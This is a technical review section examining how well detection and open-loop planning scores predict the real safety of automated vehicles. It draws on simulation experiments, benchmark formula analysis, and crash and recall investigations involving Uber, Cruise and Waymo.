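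Each planner then drove 16-second simulated events based on a 13-kilometre recorded drive in a city centre. An event counted as a success if the vehicle avoided at-fault collisions, stayed on the road, followed the traffic rules and did not stall. PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner are the two planners:

| Detector | Vehicle mAP | PDM-Closed: success | PDM-Closed: collisions | Diffusion Planner: success | Diffusion Planner: collisions |
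|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true objects) | – | 89.7% | 6.9% | 56.8% | 29.5% |
| StreamPETR, original | 0.029 | 71.4% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 38.3% |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 15.2% | 60.7% | 25.8% |
| Sparse4D, original | 0.346 | 79.9% | 17.0% | 56.1% | 31.0% |
| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 15.2% | 58.0% | 27.3% |
| Autoware's detector, original | 0.204 | 76.3% | 19.9% | 59.4% | 26.9% |
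| Autoware's detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 12.7% | 58.9% | 27.2% |

In five of the six before-and-after comparisons, success rose and collisions fell along with the gain in mAP. This is better evidence than a correlation across different designs, because each comparison uses the same detector weights, planner and events.

The exception was Autoware's detector with Diffusion Planner, where mAP doubled but the vehicle drove slightly worse. Diffusion Planner also had a higher success rate with four of the six detector versions than when it was given the true objects. Something in the planner must respond badly to an accurate object list, so further gains in mAP would not necessarily make this vehicle safer.

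Across the six detector versions, the correlation between mAP and success is 0.95 for PDM-Closed and 0.80 for Diffusion Planner. Without the original StreamPETR, which detected almost nothing, the correlations fall to 0.81 and 0.09. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the drop shows that one very weak detector can greatly increase the correlation. A high correlation that depends on such a detector gives a developer little help in choosing between two good ones.

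Even with the original StreamPETR, PDM-Closed succeeded in 71% of events. Most of these events evidently could be handled without very accurate detection, as most ordinary driving can. Success rates therefore change little with detection quality, and the collision column shows its effect more clearly. With PDM-Closed, adapting StreamPETR cut the share of events with a collision from 25.8% to 15.2%.

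### Visual understanding and driving in general-purpose models

Some recent systems drive with a vision-language model, a general model that takes images and text. These models may not produce a list of objects, so researchers test their perception with questions. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested what it calls perceptual grounding by asking 15 such models how many vehicles were in a picture, how far away an object was, or where a described object was. Harder questions tested memory across several views or moments, and prediction of what would happen next. The same models then drove 100 scenarios in CARLA, including roundabouts, merging and encounters with pedestrians.

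The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Grounding had a correlation of 0.664 with closed-loop driving, memory 0.596 and prediction 0.418. With 15 models, the approximate 95% interval for grounding is 0.23 to 0.88, so the order of the three abilities is uncertain.

All the models drove badly. The best, Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters, averaged 12.6 on a scale that apparently runs to 100, and nine of the 15 averaged less than 1.3. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between models that can barely drive. Scores on individual skills were also poor predictors of driving performance. Gemma-3 scored 5.7 out of 100 at drawing a box around an object described in words, while the second-best driving model scored 67.

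*DriveHierarchy* also included an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Training one model on questions about distance and location raised its driving score from 0.9 to 4.9, although the training included no closed-loop driving. But training on memory questions raised it to 5.2, and training on prediction questions to 4.6. The gain may therefore have come from general practice with traffic scenes rather than from better perception.

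### How driving scores are built

A detection score can be no better a guide to safety than the outcome it predicts. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score for a route as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. The main ranking uses the average of this score over all routes.

Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short CARLA routes, calculates P by multiplying a factor for each infraction. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list some of the factors: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light or driving too slowly. Three very different drives can then get almost the same score:

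| Drive | Calculation | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the route but hits a pedestrian | 100 × 0.50 | 50 |
| Stops safely halfway, with no infraction | 50 × 1 | 50 |
| Completes the route, with two penalties for slow driving | 100 × 0.70 × 0.70 | 49 |

Few people would call the first drive the best of the three. Bench2Drive's own protocol avoids the last result by reporting slow driving separately, but it still gives the first two drives the same score. Like the NDS, the driving score uses weights chosen by judgement.

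Multiplying penalties can also give a vehicle a higher score for stopping early than for finishing the route. Suppose a vehicle hits another car once in every fifth of the route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.60. It scores 20 × 0.60 = 12 if it stops after one fifth, 40 × 0.60² = 14.4 if it stops after two fifths, and only 100 × 0.60⁵ ≈ 7.8 if it finishes. A developer could therefore get the highest score by making the vehicle stop after two fifths.

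Competitors stopped early to raise their scores, and CARLA responded by replacing the exponential penalty with a linear one, which removed the advantage. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) had found that early stopping raised driving scores on long routes without improving the driving. It proposed a normalised score that grows in proportion to the distance driven. It also found that resubmitting an identical system could change its driving score by more than a point.

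Counting collisions avoids the arbitrary penalties, and Schreier and colleagues treat their collision count as a pure safety measure because it does not depend on route completion. However, a vehicle that gets stuck early has less time to crash, so collisions per kilometre would have been a fairer measure. This bias may partly explain their result that distance weighting favours defensive vehicles.

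### From NAVSIM to Bench2Drive

Closed-loop tests are slow, so many teams now rank planners on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark. It takes a four-second plan, calculates how a car would follow it, and replays the recorded movements of everyone else. The score, called PDMS, is:

PDMS = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort)/12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. An at-fault collision with another road user, or leaving the road, reduces the whole score to zero. A plan that passes every check but makes 60% of the possible progress gets a score of (5 + 3 + 2)/12 ≈ 0.83.

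NAVSIM's formula covers more of what matters than distance from the human driver's path does, but its original version gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved planned paths sideways into oncoming lanes in 42 cases, while keeping the scored properties nearly the same. The vehicle drove an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way, but the average score changed by only 0.00002. NAVSIM's second version penalises driving in the wrong direction.

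Wang and colleagues checked whether NAVSIM scores predict Bench2Drive's driving score. They collected published results for 15 driving systems, eight of which had complete results on both benchmarks. These are the correlations between the rankings:

| NAVSIM measure | Correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDMS (aggregate) | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 |
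| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

The aggregate predicted the closed-loop ranking quite well. Surprisingly, progress predicted it better than collision avoidance did, but this doesn't mean that avoiding collisions matters less for safety. The driving score directly rewards completing the route, which gives a measure of progress a built-in advantage. The eight systems also all scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on collision avoidance, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect. With only eight systems, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.45 runs from −0.37 to 0.88.

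Excluding one system, SafeDrive, raises the correlation for collision avoidance from 0.45 to 0.67. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and it ranked third on PDMS, but it came fifth on Bench2Drive.

Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive is too cautious and that penalties for slow driving and running out of time lowered its driving score. That explanation does not fit their data well. The comparison uses the protocol that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also scored higher for progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), which both beat it on Bench2Drive. Chance may explain part of the gap, since one system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive was 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

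The older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the path the human drove, was a much worse predictor of the driving score. For seven systems, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between this error and the driving score, but the ranks in their table give about −0.14. With either value, the error is of little use for predicting the ranking. UniAD had the smallest error and the second-lowest driving score. Schreier and colleagues measured a different displacement, between two plans by the same planner, and it did track driving performance.

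However, *Lao Siji* (2026), an entry in a closed-loop driving competition, reports that scores on benchmarks such as NAVSIM only weakly reflect closed-loop ability. The two findings may come from different sets of systems and different simulators. Wang and colleagues also cite Waymo research in which open-loop errors predicted closed-loop failures well among models of one design, but not across designs. If that holds generally, developers can trust an open-loop score more when comparing versions of the same system than when choosing between suppliers.

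### When training raises only the open-loop score

A correlation between existing systems says little about what happens once developers train a system to raise the score. *Beyond the Benchmark* includes a test of this, using an already trained planner and a version of the NAVSIM score with extra traffic rules. The researchers first trained the planner to imitate recorded human driving, then used reinforcement learning with the open-loop score as the reward. They tested each version in closed loop on 90 four-second events, with a generative model producing the camera images:

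| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then open-loop reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for executed driving | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The version with the highest open-loop score had the lowest success rate and the most collisions. The researchers traced the problem to the start of each plan. After training with the open-loop reward, the first part of the plan was on average 0.70 metres per second faster than the vehicle's current speed. The vehicle follows only that first part, which lasts about half a second, before it makes a new plan. If all seven new plans in a four-second event had the same excess, the vehicle would gain about 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

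The open-loop score barely changes with this error because it evaluates the whole four-second plan once. When the researchers increased the speed in the first part of recorded human plans by 1 metre per second, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. The version with the best results instead learned from a simulation in which its speed carried over from one plan to the next.

The reversal does not always happen. When the researchers repeated the experiment on NAVSIM data, training with the open-loop reward raised closed-loop success from 88.3% to 89.6% and reduced collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%. The result can also depend on how the simulator moves the car. *When the Score Becomes the Target* tested five planners in closed loop before and after optimisation, both with a controller steering a simple model of a car along each plan and with the simulator moving the car exactly as planned.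 After optimisation, three of the five planners did better with the controller but worse without it. Qwen-Drive's average score, for example, rose from 0.70 to 0.83 with the controller but fell from 0.79 to 0.40 without it.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a similar split in November. They inserted a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle into reconstructions of real streets. They then trained three driving models on examples of safe responses, and tested them both open-loop and closed-loop. These are the results for two of the models:

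| Model and stage | Collision-free, open-loop | Pedestrian hit, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before training | 26% | 36% |
| AutoVLA, after open-loop training | 58% | 75% |
| ReCogDrive, before training | 39% | 44% |
| ReCogDrive, after open-loop training | 77% | 10% |

The same procedure more than doubled AutoVLA's open-loop result but also doubled the share of closed-loop drives in which the model hit the pedestrian. ReCogDrive improved on both measures. Two further rounds of closed-loop training then reduced AutoVLA's collision rate to 12%.

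The third model, LAW, started with an open-loop result of 97% and no closed-loop collisions because it hardly moved, covering only 4% of the distance in closed loop. After open-loop training, its collision-free rate fell to 79%, but it got past the pedestrian safely in 23% of closed-loop drives, up from none. Luo and colleagues expose such behaviour by pairing every scenario with an identical one that has no pedestrian. When they left the paired scenarios out of ReCogDrive's training, its collision-free rate rose from 75% to 94%, but it had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there.

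These experiments concern scores for complete plans. A detection score measures neither the plan nor what happens when the vehicle follows it, so it is even further removed from the vehicle's behaviour. Developers who select or train detectors by mAP therefore have at least as much reason to check the result in closed loop.

### Sensor realism

Simulated sensor data can be easier or harder to interpret than real data. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting errors. If the simulation is easier than reality, the system passes tests it would fail on the road, which creates false confidence. Unrealistic flaws in a simulator create false alarms, and engineers spend time on failures that would never happen in reality. Different simulators can also give different results for the same driving system.

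Of 235 studies reviewed on this gap, only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, the system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Realistic images do not guarantee realistic results, because a detector may be affected by a difference that people can't see, or unaffected by one that looks obvious.

*Beyond the Benchmark* checked a simulator for a particular planner by giving the planner both real images and the simulator's versions of them. The planned positions after four seconds differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99% of frames. These results are reassuring for this planner over four seconds, but the decision to go or stop matters for safety, and the simulator changed it in 1% of frames.

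Schreier and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on simulated lidar. Their correlations could hold on real roads even if every detector performs worse there, but only if the detectors rank in roughly the same order. *PCLA-Bridge* (2026), which adapts CARLA driving systems for use outside the simulator, cites evidence that even systems with top CARLA scores transfer poorly to the real world.

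Luo and colleagues tested three versions of ReCogDrive on a full-size car at a closed test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. In simulation, the version trained in closed loop passed safely in 86% of drives, compared with 43% for the version trained in open loop and 15% for the original. On the track, the closed-loop version passed safely in two of five trials, the open-loop version in four and the original in one. This reversed the order of the two trained versions, but with five trials each, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The trials therefore neither confirm nor refute the simulation ranking of those two versions.

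### The behaviour of other drivers

A simulation must also include the movements of other road users. NAVSIM and the tests in *Beyond the Benchmark* replay recorded movements, which are realistic as long as the simulated vehicle behaves like the one in the recording. If it brakes for an object that isn't there, the replayed car behind keeps going, though a real driver might have slowed down. If it cuts in front of another car, that car does not brake or swerve, so Wang and colleagues warn that aggressive driving may look safer than it is.

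Simulated drivers who react avoid this problem but may react in ways that people would not. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that such models can be unstable or unrealistic, and uses replayed traffic instead. The choice between reactive and replayed traffic can change how well a detection score predicts collisions. If simulated drivers always keep a safe distance, phantom detections rarely cause collisions, so a score that mostly penalises misses will predict collisions better in simulation than in real traffic.

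### Rare events

The 36 routes in the study by Schreier and colleagues totalled about 54 kilometres per detector. That was enough to compare the detectors because the traffic was dense and the vehicles crashed often. A vehicle good enough for public roads might drive millions of kilometres between serious crashes. Those crashes may result from different errors than most crashes in CARLA do, for example missing an unusual vehicle in fog rather than an ordinary car ahead. If so, a score that ranks weak systems correctly could fail to rank strong ones correctly.

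Simulation can produce rare situations on demand, as Luo and colleagues did by adding pedestrians who were not in the original recordings. Developers can then test a dangerous situation hundreds of times without hurting anyone, but someone has to think of the situation first. To turn the results into an overall crash rate, developers also have to know how often each situation occurs on real roads, which they cannot learn from a simulator.

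## Evidence from autonomous vehicles on public roads

Vehicles on public roads also encounter situations that nobody thought to simulate. After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes reconstruct from the logs what the perception system reported and how the planner responded. Most faults are never investigated this way, and the only public record is usually a recall filing of a few pages, in which the company describes what its vehicles did wrong and how it has changed the software. Crash statistics cover far more driving but contain no information about perception.

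### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's sensors and software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 metres away from her.

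The table condenses the log in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
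| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and assumed the object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

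After most changes of class, the software therefore treated the woman as stationary again. When her class stayed the same for a moment, the software could use some of her earlier positions, but it combined them with the goal of a car or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel parallel to the Volvo. She was walking across the road the whole time, and the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

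The planner then prepared to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room. The car still did not brake. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

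After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. She turned the wheel just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

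A rough calculation shows that both the prediction and the braking rules mattered. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just early enough for the car to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Police estimated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so full braking after a delay of 0.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph.

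The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's limitations, including the failure to classify the woman and predict her path.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber's engineers already knew the case. The new version also contained other changes, so the test does not show which change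 produced the improvement.

### How detection scores would treat the Tempe crash

A detection score that ignores class would register almost no error, since the system detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash. Average precision by class would reflect the wrong labels. At ten frames a second, she would count as a missed pedestrian in 56 frames, and many of the wrong labels would also count as false detections of cars or bicycles. But in a test set with 50,000 labelled pedestrians, 56 misses lower recall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The number of misses would also be the same if the software had given her one wrong class throughout, although it would then at least have kept her earlier positions.

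MOTA, the tracking score, would drop slightly if the tracker had also treated her as a new object at each change. Losing her earlier positions affected path prediction, a step between perception and planning that none of these scores measures.

Running the planner twice, once with the perceived objects and once with the true ones, would probably have revealed the problem. The software could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. With the correct label, the plan might have changed several seconds earlier, although the NTSB also found that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking.

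### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted version of its report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's timelines and draws harsher conclusions from them.

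The Cruise taxi's perception system tracked and classified both the woman and the other car correctly until they collided, 2.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. Classification then became intermittent. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, 6.55 metres ahead. The taxi sent its brake command half a second later because it had detected something in the space ahead, rather than because it had identified a person. It hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.5 mph below its top speed. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise wrote that the taxi "braked aggressively but still made contact", but according to the log, the hard braking came after the contact.

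What happened next depended on where the software placed her:

1. The collision detection system registered an impact and looked up the last tracked position of the object.
2. The taxi's own body blocked most of the lidar's view of her. The lidar could see only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the tracked position was beside the taxi instead of in front of it.
3. The software therefore classed the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to this side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.
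4. The taxi was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software treat the spot as unacceptable.
5. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the taxi drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.
6. Her body held back the taxi's movement, and the resulting difference between wheel speeds triggered a fault mode that stopped the taxi.

Exponent found that the Cruise taxi's intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging, because its software treats any object that is not a vehicle as a person when it responds to a collision. In Tempe, the class assigned by the Uber car's software determined the predicted path. A confusion matrix would therefore describe part of the fault in the Uber car but not the fault that made the Cruise taxi drive on.

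Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the other car hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure for the latest moment to start braking, 0.78 seconds before the impact and more than two seconds after the first collision. When the other car hit her, the taxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. With a one-second response time and moderate braking at 4 m/s², it would have stopped in about 16 metres.

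Koopman's criticism of the earlier behaviour is therefore persuasive. The taxi's speed rose from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the other car were already consistent with the two colliding. But the planner checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's own. Better detection would not have corrected this, since the software had detected both of them.

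### How detection scores would treat the San Francisco crash

Any average over frames would hide a second or two of misses, because the woman would count as a correct detection for more than half a minute before the first collision. The longest gap in tracking would reflect those misses better. Danger-weighted scores would also weight them heavily, because she was a few metres ahead in the taxi's path.

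The wrong position after the impact is harder to score, because a tracked position a metre or so from the real one would still count as a match at two of the four nuScenes distance thresholds. Ordinary test recordings are also unlikely to include anyone under the vehicle. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the same software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a month would have such a collision about once every ten months at the higher rate, or once every eight years at the lower one.

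Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian, and said that the update would have kept the taxi stationary. The recall concerned only behaviour after a collision, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was also investigating how Cruise vehicles behaved around pedestrians before any collision. It had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The suspension is little help in judging the perception system because it concerned Cruise's openness as well as its driving.

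### Causes that recall filings leave open

Recall filings are much less detailed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* attributes a collision risk to wrong predictions of how articulated vehicles would move, which suggests the fault was in the software that runs after detection. The standard form has a field for the cause of the defect, but companies can leave it unanswered, as Cruise did in two other recalls. Any explanation is then in the general description.

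Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns unexpected braking when another road user is following closely. Cruise says the cause may be less precise sensing at such short range or a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead. At least one of these involves perception, but the description does not include the number of incidents with each cause. Cruise treated unexpected braking as a safety defect because some drivers do not keep a safe distance, which bears on Weast's argument that phantoms rarely cause crashes if others do.

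In the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. Some of those test vehicles may have braked for objects that weren't there, but the counts don't show whether any did.

Waymo recalled its robotaxis in 2026 because, according to NHTSA, their software may allow a vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The cause is again unclear, since the perception system may have mistaken deep water for a wet surface, or the planner may have accepted the risk of driving through it. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles drive in bad weather and updated their maps. These changes reduce the danger but do not improve perception or planning.

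Better perception might have done little to prevent some crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation and noted that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. If the sensors could not have detected the child any earlier, the important question is whether the vehicle was driving slowly enough for a street with children and parked cars, which a detection score does not measure.

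Other investigations are directly about perception. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In September 2025, Waymo's vehicles began driving past school buses while their red lights were still flashing, after first stopping or slowing down. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

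Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 units of its driving software. The vehicles have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's vehicles predict the intentions of other road users. After that release, a vehicle yielding to a stopped school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

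By this account, the vehicles had detected the bus and were already yielding to it. Perfect detection would not have prevented the fault, and the fault would not have shown up in the NDS. In the earlier example, the perception system misses the flashing lights, which is a different fault with the same result.

Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its vehicles now did better than human drivers in such situations. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that, by early January, the district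 had counted 20 incidents in that school year.

At least one later incident happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On the morning of 12 January in Austin, a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus.

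This incident suggests a perception problem more strongly than the recall does, because a system that had confidently recognised the lights would presumably not have needed a person's help. But the vehicle had stopped, and it drove on only after the person gave the wrong answer. Standard detection benchmarks would not measure this uncertainty, since they score the bounding box around the bus and not the state of its lights. Five vehicles besides Waymo's passed the bus, so human drivers break this rule too.

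On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall has worked, into Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. NHTSA has not yet established why.

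The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The first known incident was eight weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost 51 weeks after completion. If there were 20 incidents before and 30 after, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.6. School holidays and changes in fleet size would also affect the comparison. The total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is reassuring, but police do not cite every violation.

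### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The Waymo study mentioned earlier, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, also found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's researchers counted crashes of each kind, regardless of who was at fault, and divided by the distance driven. They compared the results with human crash rates derived mainly from police records for the same cities, excluding motorways.

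The comparison is strong evidence that this fleet crashed less often than human drivers in those places, but its precision depends on the type of crash. An 85% reduction could mean, for example, two serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 13. The usual 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be from 44% to 98%.

Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison over this distance. By the earlier estimate, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of no deaths.

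Waymo's employees carried out the study, although outsiders can check much of it because companies must report crashes to NHTSA. The crash rates for human drivers are less certain because many minor crashes never reach the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The reduction could also be much smaller if the comparison were with the careful and competent driver of British law instead of the average driver.

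The miles were also driven with many versions of the software. The study covers driving up to January 2025, seven months before the release that made vehicles pass school buses. The study is therefore evidence about Waymo's record and development methods, but it cannot rule out a new fault in a later version.

### Low crash rates alongside repeated violations

A fleet can have few crashes and still repeatedly break the same rule, because most violations do not cause a crash. For example, passing a stopped school bus injures a child only if one is crossing at that moment and the vehicle fails to stop. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles. At Weast's rate of one injury accident per 1.5 million miles, human drivers would cause about 67 over that distance, and a fleet with 80% fewer would have about 13. If the fleet also passes 200 stopped school buses, and one pass in 1,000 injures a child,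 that adds 0.2 expected injuries, too few to show up in the total.

Waymo noted in its recall filing that its sensors remained fully able to detect people while a vehicle passed a bus. A vehicle that senses in all directions may well be less dangerous than a distracted driver who never notices the bus. But the sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind the bus, who can step out with little warning. The law avoids this problem by requiring everyone to stop.

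A driver who misunderstands the rule endangers the children on one route, whereas the August software release introduced the same fault into a whole fleet within weeks. But Waymo could also update every vehicle in less than two weeks, which no one can do with human drivers.

### Missing data on scores and crashes

Companies do not publish the perception scores of the software they deploy, so no public dataset links a detection score to a crash rate. Such a dataset would need each release's score on a fixed test, the miles driven with that release and the crashes in those miles. Companies have to report crashes, but not the perception errors that came before them.

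Even with such data, the link would be hard to measure. Suppose one release has an injury crash every 3 million miles and the next has 20% fewer. A company would have to drive about a billion miles with each release to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Releases also change several things at once. Waymo's school bus update included other improvements to behaviour around buses, and Uber's new version changed both prediction and braking. If crashes fell after such a release, the crash rate alone would not show whether perception was responsible.

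Investigations can trace one error through the whole system, but they begin with a crash or a violation. If a perception system loses track of a thousand pedestrians and one of them is hurt, the public record contains only that case. To find out what share of such errors is dangerous, researchers would also need records of the other 999 cases, which are in the companies' own logs.

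## Perception requirements and the safety case

Crashes and recalls show which errors did harm, but a developer has to decide before the vehicle reaches public roads what its perception must get right. The developer has to turn a rule for the whole vehicle, such as "stop for pedestrians at crossings", into requirements that engineers can test on perception alone. The safety case is where the developer then explains why meeting those requirements makes the vehicle safe enough.

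### From a driving rule to a perception requirement

Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, start from the hazards:

1. For each situation in the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the vehicle has to handle), work out which wrong actions could cause a crash.
2. List the facts the vehicle must know to avoid those actions. A large pothole matters for safety, for example, but slight roughness matters only for comfort.
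3. For each fact, set limits on how far away perception must establish it, how quickly, and with how much uncertainty.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, did this for a car approaching a crossing in Britain in daylight. The hazard is that the car fails to stop for someone who is crossing. From it, they derived three requirements on perception:

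| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away | The car needs this distance to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road |
| Miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame out of five | The next component ignores changes that last only one frame |
| Place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their real position | The researchers judged this a sufficient safety margin |

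"Near" means within a metre of the crossing, and the researchers assume that anyone that close is about to cross.

The 50-metre figure depends heavily on the assumed braking rate. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car loses about 20 km/h every second, so from 60 km/h it stops in three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres give it 1.5 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and start braking. This is a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², which many passengers would experience as hard braking. At a gentle 2 m/s², the car would need 69 metres for braking alone, so detecting the pedestrian at 50 metres would be too late for a comfortable stop.

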